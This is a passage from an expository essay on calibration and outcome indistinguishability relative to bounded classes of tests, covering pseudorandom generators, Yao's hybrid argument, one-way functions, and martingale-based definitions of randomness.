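# Calibration and Indistinguishability Relative to Bounded Classes of Tests

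## What does it mean to be unbeatable relative to a class of tests?

A forecast of a single event is hard to call right or wrong. If a program gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, neither survival nor death contradicts the forecast. If a thousand patients had the same record, we could check the forecast by counting how many survived. But modern records hold so many measurements that each one is unique, so there is no such group to count. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) start from this difficulty and ask a question that can be tested with data: can anyone with limited computing power show, from cases and their outcomes, that the forecasts are wrong?

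Several fields arrived at similar questions in different ways. Cryptographers ask whether an efficient program can tell a computed string from coin tosses. Researchers who study random sequences ask whether a gambler can get rich by betting on the next bit. Learning theorists, complexity theorists, and the economists and statisticians who study forecasters have their own versions, and one theory applies the idea to probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In every version, the theorist fixes a class of checkers and requires that none of them succeed. The guarantee covers only that class, so a checker just outside it may easily beat a forecast that no checker in the class can beat.

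### The common template

A case x is the record the predictor gets, such as a patient's file, a day's weather readings or a string of bits. Each case has an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. A *predictor* is a function p that assigns to each case a probability p(x) that y = 1. The *true probabilities*, written p\*, are the actual probabilities that y = 1 given the record. They may all be 0 or 1, since the record may determine the outcome. We observe only outcomes, not p\*, and we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether any chance was involved.

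A direct comparison of p with p\* is therefore out of reach, but one can compare two sets of data. One set holds real pairs (x, y). The other has cases from the same population, each with a *simulated* outcome ỹ in place of the real one: a toss of a coin that lands 1 with probability p(x). A *test*, which the literature also calls a distinguisher, is a procedure that looks at a case and an outcome, and sometimes at the predictor, and then accepts or rejects. Its *advantage* is the difference between its chance of accepting real data and its chance of accepting simulated data. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if the advantage is at most ε for every test in the class:

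For every test A in the class: | Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, ỹ)] | ≤ ε.

In the older literature on forecasting, a good forecaster should pass a test, and a higher chance of passing is better. Dwork and colleagues do not treat acceptance as a sign of quality. They illustrate the difference with a procedure that reads many samples, estimates how often the outcome is 1 in each of two groups, and accepts less often the further apart the two rates are. If the groups differ, this procedure often rejects real data, and a good predictor must make it reject simulated data just as often. Below, "passing" a test means only that the test's advantage is at most ε.

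A class of tests can be a list of, say, ten tests, but it is usually defined by a limit on computing power, such as circuit size or running time. A circuit is a network of elementary logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) with a fixed number of input bits, and its *size* is the number of gates. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This is the conventional line between feasible and infeasible computation.

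If the class of tests has no limit, only a predictor close to p\* can pass. The class then includes the test that accepts when y = 1 and p\*(x) is larger than p(x), whose advantage is the average amount by which p falls short of p\*. It also includes the test with the inequality reversed, which measures the average excess. These two tests are enough to rule out any predictor far from p\*. But both use p\*, and computing p\* may take far more time than any checker has.

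### Two coins and their XOR

Let a case consist of two fair coin tosses, the bits a and b, and let the outcome be y = a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree, so every true probability is 0 or 1. Now take the predictor that always outputs 1/2.

A test that reads only a and y cannot distinguish the real data from the simulated data. In the real data, b is a fair coin whatever the value of a, so y is 1 half the time for either value of a, and each of the four combinations of a and y has probability one quarter. In the simulated data, ỹ is a fair coin by construction, so the four combinations of a and ỹ have the same probabilities. The two distributions are identical, so every such test has advantage exactly 0, however much computing power it uses. By symmetry, the same holds for tests that read only b and y.

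A test that reads both bits can accept exactly when the outcome equals a XOR b. It always accepts real data and accepts simulated data half the time, so its advantage is 1/2. This test therefore beats the constant predictor, which is unbeatable by tests that read only one input bit.

Other predictors also do surprisingly well here. The table gives the largest advantage any test can reach for each set of inputs the test reads besides the outcome.

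| Predictor | One bit | Both bits | The prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Exact: a XOR b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed: 1 − (a XOR b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The information a test can see matters as much as how fast it runs. The reversed predictor is certain and wrong in every case, but no test that sees only one bit and the outcome can detect this, because the predictor's simulated outcomes, like the real ones, look like fair coin tosses when paired with either bit alone. A test that also sees the prediction detects the error immediately, because the outcome never matches it.

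The XOR of two bits is easy to compute, so the example depends on hiding data. The same effect occurs when the data is available but the computation is too hard. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which p\* is 1 for one half and 0 for the other. No efficient observer can guess which half a given case belongs to noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Predicting 1/2 for every case is then the best feasible account of the outcomes, even though each record contains enough information to determine its outcome and every prediction is off by 1/2.

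### Calibration

The table's last column corresponds to *calibration*. A *level set* is the set of all cases to which the predictor gives the same probability v, and a predictor is calibrated if a fraction v of the cases in each level set have outcome 1. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), shows that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (p(x), y) and (p(x), ỹ) have the same distribution. Calibration is therefore the template applied to tests that depend only on the prediction and the outcome.

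Calibration tests are a weak class. A forecaster who always announces the long-run average passes them, though the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Two forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day and both be calibrated, because each number is an average over a different set of days. The tutorial *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) uses an imaginary hospital in which 80% of female patients and 20% of male patients develop sepsis, with 50% overall. Predicting 50% for every patient is calibrated over the whole hospital, but it is 30 percentage points too low for female patients and 30 too high for male patients. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a class, so it rules out this predictor if the class includes those two groups.

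### Errors, simulations and money

For tests that read one case at a time, three conditions are equivalent: no test finds a pattern in the errors, no test tells real outcomes from simulated ones, and no bettor makes money. The proof takes one line of algebra.

Let f(x, y) be 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. Since y takes only two values, one can write f(x, y) = u(x) + w(x)·y, with u(x) = f(x, 0) and w(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0). The term u(x) has the same average on real and simulated data and cancels. The average of ỹ for a given case is p(x). What remains of the advantage, before taking the absolute value, is

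E[ w(x)·(y − p(x)) ],

where E stands for the average over the population. Gopalan and Hu derive this for tests that read only the prediction, and the same steps work when the test reads the case. The quantity y − p(x) is the predictor's error. A test has an advantage exactly when its weight w is correlated with the errors, which is to say when it has found a pattern in them. Collina and colleagues take this average as their definition and give the imaginary world in which the predictions are the true probabilities a name, "Optimistica".

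Suppose next that the predictor must buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if y = 1, at the price p(x) each. A bettor who buys w(x) tickets, where a negative number means selling, gains w(x)·(y − p(x)). The bettor's average gain is the expression above. If it is negative, reversing every bet turns the average loss into an equal gain. In the XOR example, the price is always 1/2. A bettor who knows only a breaks even on average under any strategy, but one who knows both bits can gain 1/2 on every ticket by buying when the bits differ and selling when they agree.

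The same example can be spread over time in a financial market. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) calls a market efficient with respect to given resources if no strategy using them can make a profit, so a market might be efficient for a day-trader but not for a hedge fund. The paper considers strategies that see only the last m daily price changes, and proves that for every m some market is efficient for memory m but not for memory m + 1. For m = 1, the proof builds a market from three-day blocks. The first two price changes in each block are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the third is their product, which is XOR in other notation. A trader who remembers only one day has an expected profit of zero, but a trader who remembers two days can bet on the product, winning on the third day of each block and breaking even on average on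 the other days.

The three readings differ somewhat when a test reads a long string of outcomes at once, because such a test need not identify any single bit as suspicious. Andrew Yao's 1982 argument, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents in current notation, still converts any such distinguisher into a procedure that guesses the next bit better than chance.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

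Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, had a similar informal notion. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory wiki Arbital, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors. Such an agent need not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But the observer should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, since the agent could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. The article's precedent is the price of a heavily traded share, which may be wrong even though ordinary investors cannot predict which way it will move.

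"Cannot predict the direction of the errors" is, nearly word for word, the condition that E[w(x)·(y − p(x))] is close to 0 for every weight w the observer can compute. The article adds that efficiency implicitly requires the agent to be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any the observer has. The template makes this exact and shows what it depends on. Let the observer have a forecast q of their own. Expanding the square gives

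E[(y − q)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2·E[(q − p)(y − p)] + E[(q − p)²].

If the class contains a test whose weight is q(x) − p(x), the middle term can lower the total by at most 2ε, so the observer's squared error is at least the predictor's minus 2ε. Such a weight requires tests that accept with some probability, rather than always or never. If the class lacks that test, this bound can fail. In the XOR example, the constant prediction 1/2 passes every calibration test, but an observer who reads both bits makes no errors.

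The informal version leaves three matters open, and the theories differ in how they settle them.

- *Which observer.* The article speaks of "you" and of all humanity. It does not fix how long the observer may think, or with what machines. A class of tests with a bound on size or running time does.
- *What data.* The observer might see the agent's whole record or a part of it, and might or might not see the estimate before guessing at its error. The reversed predictor shows how much hangs on this. A guarantee can also lapse when the record grows: a genome identifies nearly every person uniquely and still does not determine whether they will repay a loan, as Dwork and colleagues remark, and tests that read an enriched record may gain an advantage that no earlier test had.
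- *What tolerance.* A single number ε is not enough, because its meaning depends on the tests. Gopalan and Hu give a case with two equally common inputs, one always followed by 0 and the other always by 1. Predicting 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated. Shift the predictions to 0.499 and 0.501 and a test with a sharp threshold at 1/2 has advantage 0.499, while tests that respond only gradually to the prediction barely register the change.

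A reader commenting on the Arbital article objected that efficiency roughly means being smarter than the observer in every way, while most of the systems people discuss are smarter only in some ways. The objection is fair when applied to efficiency across all domains, but it is weaker against the template, which covers only the tests on the list.

### On average, in the long run, or against an adversary

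So far the cases have come from a fixed population, which is the setting Dwork and colleagues use. The guarantee holds on average over that population, so the inequality may stop holding if the population changes.

Other theories concern one infinite sequence. A weather forecaster faces a single history, and the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in the early 1980s that forecasts should at least be calibrated along it. Later authors required calibration on many subsequences at once, such as the even days, the prime-numbered days, or the days that follow exactly 40 days of rain. Logical induction, the theory of probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, also provides guarantees about an infinite sequence. Guarantees about a limit don't constrain any finite stretch, so a forecaster could do badly for a million years and still satisfy them.

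The remaining setting does not assume that true probabilities exist. In each round an adversary picks a case, the predictor announces a probability, possibly choosing it at random, and the adversary reveals the outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, compare the total of a test's outputs on the actual outcomes over T rounds with the total expected if the outcomes were drawn from the predictor's own distributions. They require the gap between these totals to grow more slowly than T, whatever the adversary does. Even if the outcomes did come from those distributions, chance alone would produce a gap of about √T, and their algorithm achieves a gap of that order for some infinite classes of tests. For a finite list of N tests, Collina and colleagues give a number of rounds of order log(N)/ε², where ε is the tolerance. For a million tests and a tolerance of 0.01, this is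 roughly 140,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

This form assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it seems to be the strongest. But it covers only the rounds actually played. We must again assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones to say anything about it.

### Which side has more computing power

The template limits the tests but not the predictor. Dwork and colleagues prove that for tests of circuit size s, including tests that receive the prediction for the case at hand, a predictor of size on the order of s/ε² suffices, however complicated p\* is. With ε = 0.01, the predictor can be about ten thousand times larger than any one test. A predictor can also withstand tests larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* that every function with outputs 0 and 1, however complex, has a "supersimulator".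 This is a randomized circuit of polynomial size whose outputs cannot be distinguished from the real ones with constant advantage, even by polynomially larger tests.

When a predictor is smaller than its tests, passing is an achievement because a simple object has stood in for a complicated one under closer scrutiny than it could itself carry out. When the predictor is much stronger than its tests, passing is easier and harder to interpret. Suppose a predictor can read both coins, while each test can read only one of them, along with the prediction and the outcome. The predictor passes whether it answers a XOR b or always answers 1/2. Every test has advantage 0 in both cases, so passing does not show whether the predictor read the coins.

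## How can a computed string look random to every efficient test?

In the XOR example, the constant prediction 1/2 passed some tests because their input left out one of the coins. Cryptographers want the same result when the test's input is the whole string and only its running time is limited. Suppose two people share a secret 100-bit key and a program stretches it into 1,000 bits. They can use the longer string to hide a message, provided that an eavesdropper cannot exploit the fact that a program produced it.

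Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, use a coin toss to explain how randomness depends on the computing resources of the person betting. A player who bets while the coin is in the air should win half the time, although the coin's motion already determines how it will land. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before the player can start a calculation. With a computer fast enough to photograph the coin and calculate its motion, the player might win 51% of the time.

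Older generators were not built to withstand such an opponent. A common design computes each number from the previous one, x, as the remainder when ax + b is divided by n. With well-chosen constants the numbers look well mixed, but Blum and Micali cite Joan Plumstead's result that an observer can infer the sequence without knowing a, b or n. Goldreich (2008) warns in *Pseudorandom Generators* that a generator can pass some list of statistical tests and still fail the next one. The theory that appeared between 1982 and 1984 replaces the list with the class of all efficient tests.

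### Efficient tests and negligible advantage

This class came from work on encryption. In a public-key scheme anyone can encrypt, so if each message has only one encryption, an eavesdropper who suspects the message is "yes" can encrypt "yes" and compare. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, prevent this by tossing coins during encryption, so each message has many possible encryptions. They require that whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its encryption, the adversary could also compute without the encryption. Blum and Micali restate one of Goldwasser and Micali's results in terms of tests: small circuits cannot distinguish encryptions of one message from encryptions of another if and only if they cannot guess a single encrypted bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

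Two definitions make "noticeably" exact. A function of n is *negligible* if it eventually stays below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Two families of distributions over strings, each with one distribution for every n, are *computationally indistinguishable* if every randomized polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

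A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm G that turns a seed z of n fair coin tosses into a longer string, computationally indistinguishable from a string u of equally many fair coin tosses. For every polynomial-time test D and every polynomial q,

| Pr[D accepts G(z)] − Pr[D accepts u] | < 1/q(n)

for all sufficiently large n. The test may depend on the program G but does not receive the seed. It may also take longer than G, for instance the cube of G's running time.

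In the terms introduced above, a case is the string of bits so far, the outcome is the next bit, and the predictor always answers 1/2. The real outcomes come from the generator, and the simulated ones come from fair coin flips. The prediction 1/2 passes every efficient test, even though the true probabilities are usually far from 1/2. A 100-bit seed holds only 100 bits of uncertainty, so someone with unlimited time who knows the earlier bits of a 1,000-bit output faces, on average, at most a tenth of a bit of uncertainty about the next one.

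Since the class contains all efficient tests, the guarantee extends to uses that nobody had in mind when designing G. If a simulation gave noticeably different results with G's output than with real coins, running it and checking its result would be an efficient test with a noticeable advantage. Goldreich's exact version of this argument shows that no efficient procedure can find inputs on which the substitution matters, but it does not rule out that such inputs exist.

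### Turning any test into a next-bit predictor

An efficient test may count the ones in a string, try to compress it, or do something much less familiar. Blum and Micali required that no small circuit, given the first bits of the output, can guess the next bit with probability noticeably above 1/2. Yao proved that this requirement is equivalent to passing every efficient test, although it looks far weaker.

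One direction is easy, because any next-bit predictor can be turned into a test. The test has the predictor guess one bit of the string and accepts if the guess is right. On fair coin flips, it accepts exactly half the time. If the predictor is right with probability 0.5001 on the generator's output, the test has advantage 0.0001.

The proof of the other direction starts with a test A whose chance of accepting the generator's 1,000-bit output is 0.1 higher than its chance of accepting 1,000 fair coin tosses. If the chance is 0.1 lower, swapping A's answers makes it 0.1 higher. The proof then connects the two distributions through a series of mixtures, called *hybrids*.

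1. For each i from 0 to 1,000, let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator's output and whose other bits are fresh coin tosses. Then H₀ consists entirely of coin tosses and H₁₀₀₀ is the generator's output.
2. Let aᵢ be the probability that A accepts Hᵢ. The total difference a₁₀₀₀ − a₀ is 0.1, and it is the sum of 1,000 steps aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁. The average step is 0.0001, so at least one step is that large. Fix such an i.
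3. Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ differ only in the source of bit i, which is a coin toss in Hᵢ₋₁ and the generator's own bit in Hᵢ.
4. To predict bit i from the first i − 1 bits, toss a coin c as a provisional value for bit i, fill the remaining places with coin tosses, and run A. If A accepts, guess c. If A rejects, guess the opposite.

Let r be the probability that A accepts when c is the right bit, and w the probability that A accepts when c is wrong. Since c is right half the time, the guess is right with probability r/2 + (1 − w)/2, which equals 1/2 + (r − w)/2. When c is right, A reads a sample of Hᵢ, so r = aᵢ. Over both cases together, A's input is a sample of Hᵢ₋₁, so (r + w)/2 = aᵢ₋₁. Subtracting gives (r − w)/2 = aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁, so the predictor is right with probability 1/2 + (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁), which is at least 0.5001.

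The lecture notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* state the general rule that a test A with advantage ε on m bits yields a next-bit predictor with advantage ε/m. The predictor runs A once and tosses at most m coins, so it is nearly as fast as A. A circuit can have the best position i built in. An algorithm without i built in can choose a position at random, and its average success over all positions is still 0.5001.

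If an efficient test succeeds noticeably, some efficient predictor does too, so prediction tests are therefore as strong as all efficient tests here. Dividing the advantage by m doesn't affect the definition, because m is at most a polynomial in n, but at a fixed size the loss is considerable. It takes roughly a hundred strings to distinguish an advantage of 0.1 from chance, and roughly a hundred million to see that a guesser is right 50.01% of the time.

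Sometimes the loss comes from the proof, and a better predictor exists. Suppose that each of 1,000 bits is independently 1 with probability 0.504. A test that accepts strings with more than 502 ones accepts about 54% of these strings and about 44% of uniformly random strings, so its advantage is about 0.1. The predictor built from this test is right only about 50.01% of the time, because a single bit rarely decides whether the count exceeds 502. A predictor that always guesses 1 does better and is right 50.4% of the time.

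The equivalence requires predicting one bit at a time. Blum and Micali make this point about an earlier generator by Adi Shamir, which outputs whole numbers that are hard to predict. A number can be hard to predict even if each of its bits is heavily biased. If every bit of a 100-bit number is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the best guess at the whole number is right about once in 38,000 tries. The equivalence also requires the class of tests to contain the predictor that the proof builds from each test. The class of all polynomial-time algorithms contains these predictors, but a short list of tests may not.

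### One-way functions

Pseudorandom generators exist only if some computations are hard to reverse. A function f is *one-way* if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it but every randomized polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

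Goldreich proves the easy half, that a pseudorandom generator is hard to invert. If an efficient algorithm could often recover a seed from the output of a generator that doubles the length of its n-bit seed, a test could run that algorithm on a 2n-bit string and check whether the returned seed produces the string. The check would often succeed on the generator's outputs, but on a random string it would succeed with probability at most 2^−n, because at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) strings have a seed. The test would therefore have a noticeable advantage, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from random strings.

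The other half is simplest when f permutes its inputs. Even then, f(x) may give away part of x. Goldwasser and Micali mention raising a suitable number g to the power x and taking the remainder modulo a large prime. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from the result in general, a problem known as the discrete logarithm, but the last bit of x is easy to find. The construction therefore needs a *hard-core* bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Blum and Micali showed how to get such a bit from the discrete logarithm, assuming that the problem is hard. Their generator, in simplified form, starts from a random seed z and outputs

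b(z), b(f(z)), b(f(f(z))), …

When this string is read from right to left and the next bit is b(x), the bits already read are b(f(x)), b(f(f(x))) and so on, which anyone can compute from f(x). A successful next-bit predictor would therefore guess b(x) from f(x), contrary to the choice of b. So the reversed string is unpredictable and, by Yao's theorem, indistinguishable from coin tosses. Reversing a string takes hardly any time, so the original string is also indistinguishable from coin tosses, and therefore unpredictable from left to right.

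A general one-way function may send many inputs to the same output, so f(x) need not be uniformly random even when x is. Håstad and colleagues solve this problem with hashing, using a property now called pseudoentropy. But in the version Goldreich describes, a generator with an n-bit seed is guaranteed only the hardness of inverting the function on about n^(1/8) bits. Matching the hardness of a one-way function on 100-bit inputs would therefore take a seed of about 10¹⁶ bits.

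The argument lacks a proof that one-way functions exist. The National Academies, in *Probability and Algorithms* (1992), called their existence the central unsolved question of the theory, and Goldreich's 2008 account still treats it as an assumption. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The evidence for one-way functions is mostly that mathematicians have worked on problems such as factoring for centuries without finding a fast method.

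The difficulty lies in computing the strings efficiently, since a counting argument of the kind Goldreich mentions proves that suitable strings exist. If N strings are picked at random, then for any one test, the fraction of them it accepts differs from its acceptance rate on fair coins by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). There are at most 2^(O(s·log s)) circuits of size s, so if N is of order s·log(s)/ε², some list of N strings keeps this difference within ε for all of these circuits at once. But the argument gives no feasible way to find the list.

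### Generators that run longer than their tests

Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson wanted to use generators for a different purpose, to remove coin tosses from algorithms. Suppose that an algorithm tosses ℓ coins and answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least 2/3. One can instead run it on the generator's output for every n-bit seed and take the majority answer. This already takes 2^n runs, so one may as well let the generator take time exponential in n, which can be longer than the algorithm's own running time. The majority answer is correct if every circuit of size ℓ² has an advantage below 1/6, since the fraction of correct answers then stays above 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

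Their generator uses a function f with a one-bit answer that small circuits cannot guess noticeably better than chance. It applies f to the seed bits at ℓ sets of positions, chosen so that any two sets overlap only slightly, and outputs the ℓ answers. Goldreich's proof that this works starts from Yao's theorem, by which a test with advantage 1/6 would give a predictor that guesses some output bit f(x), where x is the seed bits in one set, from the earlier output bits with an advantage of order 1/ℓ. Fixing the seed bits outside x at the values that maximize the predictor's advantage makes each earlier output bit depend only on the few positions its set shares with x, so a small look-up table can supply it. The predictor and the tables together form a small circuit that guesses f(x) from x alone, which contradicts the assumption about f.

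This generator withstands even tests that receive the seed, because they don't have enough time to compute the output from it. A cryptographic generator cannot, since a test with the seed could run the generator and compare its output with the string. With a sufficiently hard f, a seed of length proportional to log(ℓ) is enough, and trying every seed takes only polynomial time. Suppose, then, that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size at all but finitely many input lengths, which is also unproved. Then every yes-or-no problem that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves with error at most 1/3 also has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm.

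In *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* (2023), Guy Rothblum writes that in cryptography the object that imitates randomness is usually less complex than the tests, while in complexity theory its complexity is polynomial in theirs. The predictors in outcome indistinguishability, which Rothblum developed with Dwork and others, may be larger than their tests, so they are closer to Nisan and Wigderson's generators.

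### More time and more samples

A generator with a 100-bit seed produces at most 2^100 of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. A test with unlimited time can run the generator on every seed, accept the given string if it is among the outputs, and reject it otherwise. This test accepts every output of the generator and accepts a random string with probability at most 2^−900, so its advantage is almost 1. At a billion seeds per second, it would take about 40 trillion years. A test that tries only 2^60 seeds already has an advantage of about 2^−40, which is why the definition requires the advantage to be negligible rather than zero. The definition also covers only sufficiently large n, so it implies nothing about 100-bit seeds. A guarantee for those seeds requires an explicit bound on the advantage of tests with a given running time.

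The guarantee is about the distribution of outputs. Each output has a short description (the program and the seed), so it does not count as random under definitions that apply to individual strings and ignore computing time.

A test may also read several strings, each from a fresh seed. If every efficient test of one string has advantage at most ε, then every efficient test of k strings has advantage at most kε, provided that the tester can efficiently generate samples from both distributions. The proof is another hybrid argument, in which the k samples from one distribution are replaced with samples from the other, one at a time. Some step must account for at least 1/k of the total advantage. A test of a single string can put that string in the position that changes at this step and generate the other k − 1 samples itself. Goldreich notes that the condition on generating samples is essential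 for polynomial-time tests. The condition is unnecessary for circuits, which can have suitable samples built in, although this makes them larger.

How quickly the advantage grows with the number of samples depends on how the distributions differ. Suppose one source matches another except that, with probability 0.01, it outputs a string the other never produces. One sample gives an advantage of 0.01, and ten samples give about 0.096, close to the bound of 0.1. One toss also gives an advantage of 0.01 in distinguishing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair coin. But 100 tosses give only about 0.08, because the advantage at first grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is about 0.68.

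This growth is harmless in cryptography because a negligible advantage stays negligible after polynomially many samples. But predictors learned from data usually have a fixed tolerance, such as 0.01. So an auditor who reads 10,000 cases together may be able to tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones, even though every test of a single case stays within the tolerance.

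## How does the meaning of randomness change with the computing power of the tests?

The guarantee for a pseudorandom generator does not cover any single string, but people do judge single records. If we saw a record of 100 coin tosses, all heads, we would suspect the coin, yet a fair coin produces this record with probability 2^−100, the same as any other record of 100 tosses. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) traces how mathematicians from 1919 onward tried to define randomness for individual sequences. Their definitions fit the template if the predictor gives every bit probability 1/2 and the tests examine one sequence of outcomes. The sequence is infinite because there is no sharp line between random and non-random strings of a fixed length.

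### Selection rules

Richard von Mises wanted to base probability theory on sequences he called collectives. In a collective, the share of ones converges to a limit, and it converges to the same limit along every subsequence that a gambler could pick out without seeing the bits in advance. The share of ones in the alternating sequence 010101… converges to 1/2, but the sequence is not a collective because a gambler who picks the even positions gets only ones.

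A *selection rule* uses only the earlier bits to determine whether to select the next one. It can select the bits at prime-numbered positions or the bits that follow a 1, but it cannot select "the bits that are 1". Von Mises took his evidence from casinos, where thousands of people had tried systems of this kind and lost in the long run.

The definition depends on which rules we admit. If we admit every rule, then for any given sequence some rule selects exactly the positions of its 1s, so no interesting collective exists. Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for every countable family of rules. In 1940 Alonzo Church chose the family of all rules that an algorithm can compute, which is countable because there are only countably many algorithms. From here on, we take the limiting frequency to be 1/2.

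### Ville's theorem

Jean Ville published a damaging objection in 1939. He proved that for any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence in which ones have limiting frequency 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence the rules select, but the running frequency of ones never falls below 1/2. For a fair coin, the chance that ones never fall behind zeros in n tosses is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8% for 100 tosses, 0.8% for 10,000, and zero in the limit.

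Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, give a short proof, with the roles of zeros and ones exchanged. The proof starts with a finite list of k rules. A bit's signature is the set of rules that would select it, which is known before the bit is written. There are at most 2^k signatures.

1. The first time a signature comes up, write 1. The second time, write 0, and keep alternating separately for each signature.
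2. Every 0 then has an earlier 1 with the same signature as its partner, so the zeros can never outnumber the ones.
3. The bits that a rule selects are exactly the bits whose signatures contain that rule. Among them, the ones lead by at most one for each signature, and so by at most 2^k in total. If the rule selects infinitely many bits, a lead of this size becomes negligible and the share of ones tends to 1/2.

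If the only rule selects every bit that follows a 1, the procedure writes 11001100… and the rule selects the second, third, sixth and seventh bits, which are 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

With an infinite list of rules, every signature could be new, and the procedure would then write only ones. Adding the rules gradually doesn't solve this problem, because an old rule might select a bit only when some newly added rule does too, so the bits it selects would keep having new signatures. Lieb and colleagues therefore cut off each signature at some rule number i. Along the bits that a given rule selects, once i is at least the rule's own number, the cutoff can rise from i to i + 1 only after at least 3^i bits with cutoff i. Since a cutoff of i allows at most 2^i signatures, the unpaired ones shrink as a share of the selected bits roughly like (2/3)^i.

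The counts of ones and zeros in the resulting sequence also stay too close together. After a million fair tosses, one side typically leads by about 1,000. Lieb and colleagues can keep the lead of ones after n bits below any fixed power of n, up to a constant factor, by replacing 3^i with a faster-growing number.

### Why more selection rules do not help

If the theorem is applied to all of Church's computable rules, the lead of ones over zeros must grow without limit. Otherwise the lead would return to some value d infinitely often and, after some position T, never fall below it. Each time the lead was d after T, the next bit would have to be 1, so the computable rule "after position T, select the next bit whenever the lead is d" would select only ones.

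A gambler who arrives with $1 and stakes $1 on a 1 at every toss therefore never goes into debt, and her capital grows beyond any bound. Her strategy requires no calculation. The selection rules don't detect her winnings because they measure only the average gain per bet, which tends to zero. More computing power can't fix this flaw in how the tests measure success, because the theorem covers every countable set of rules, even uncomputable ones. Farina and Perdomo's requirement leaves room for a similar failure, because it too limits only the average gap per round.

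Some experts at the time were not persuaded, including William Feller, who reviewed one of Ville's early papers and could not understand why anyone would want to change the rules so that any set of probability zero could be excluded. Bienvenu and Shen also mention a milder reading, in which von Mises meant his two properties to capture only what is needed to define probability, and a random sequence may have to satisfy more.

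### Martingales

Ville replaced selection rules with gamblers who have limited capital. A gambler starts with some positive amount and may bet any part of it on the next bit at even odds, but may not borrow. We can describe a strategy by the function m that gives the gambler's capital after each finite string w of outcomes. Because the odds are fair, the current capital is the average of the two possible next values:

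m(w) = ( m(w0) + m(w1) ) / 2.

A nonnegative function with this property is a *martingale*, and it wins on a sequence if the capital along that sequence is unbounded.

The gambler's capital measures evidence against the coin being fair. On fair tosses the average capital stays at its starting value, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching $C. Conversely, if a set of sequences has probability zero, some martingale wins on every sequence in the set. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the quantitative form, which is that an event has probability below ε exactly when some martingale that starts at 1 exceeds 1/ε whenever the event happens. Statisticians also call this result "Ville's theorem", but it differs from the one about selection rules.

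We can also mix countably many martingales by dividing a starting capital among the gamblers, using positive weights that add up to 1. Their total capital is again a martingale, and it wins exactly when at least one of them does. But we still have to limit the class of martingales, because no sequence withstands all of them. For any sequence, there is a gambler who always bets everything on that sequence's next bit.

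### Martin-Löf and Schnorr

Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition calls a sequence random if it satisfies every law of probability whose exceptions an algorithm can enclose. A law is a property that holds with probability 1. The definition restricts the laws because no sequence satisfies all of them, since every sequence violates the law "differs from this particular sequence". To enclose a law's exceptions, the algorithm must, given any ε > 0, list finite strings such that every exception begins with one of them and the probabilities that fair tosses begin with these strings add up to at most ε.

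A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it is not an exception to any such law. Because there are only countably many algorithms, the set of exceptions to at least one of these laws has probability zero, so almost every sequence is random. No computable sequence is random, because for every n an algorithm can print its first n bits, and the set of sequences that begin with those bits has probability 2^−n.

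Claus-Peter Schnorr restated this definition in terms of betting. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no *lower semicomputable* martingale wins on it. For such a martingale, an algorithm can list increasingly accurate lower bounds on the gambler's capital, but we may never know how close they are to the true value. Schnorr saw no good reason to allow approximation from below without approximation from above, and he considered two weaker requirements.

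- A sequence is *computably random* if no martingale wins on it whose values an algorithm can compute to any desired precision.
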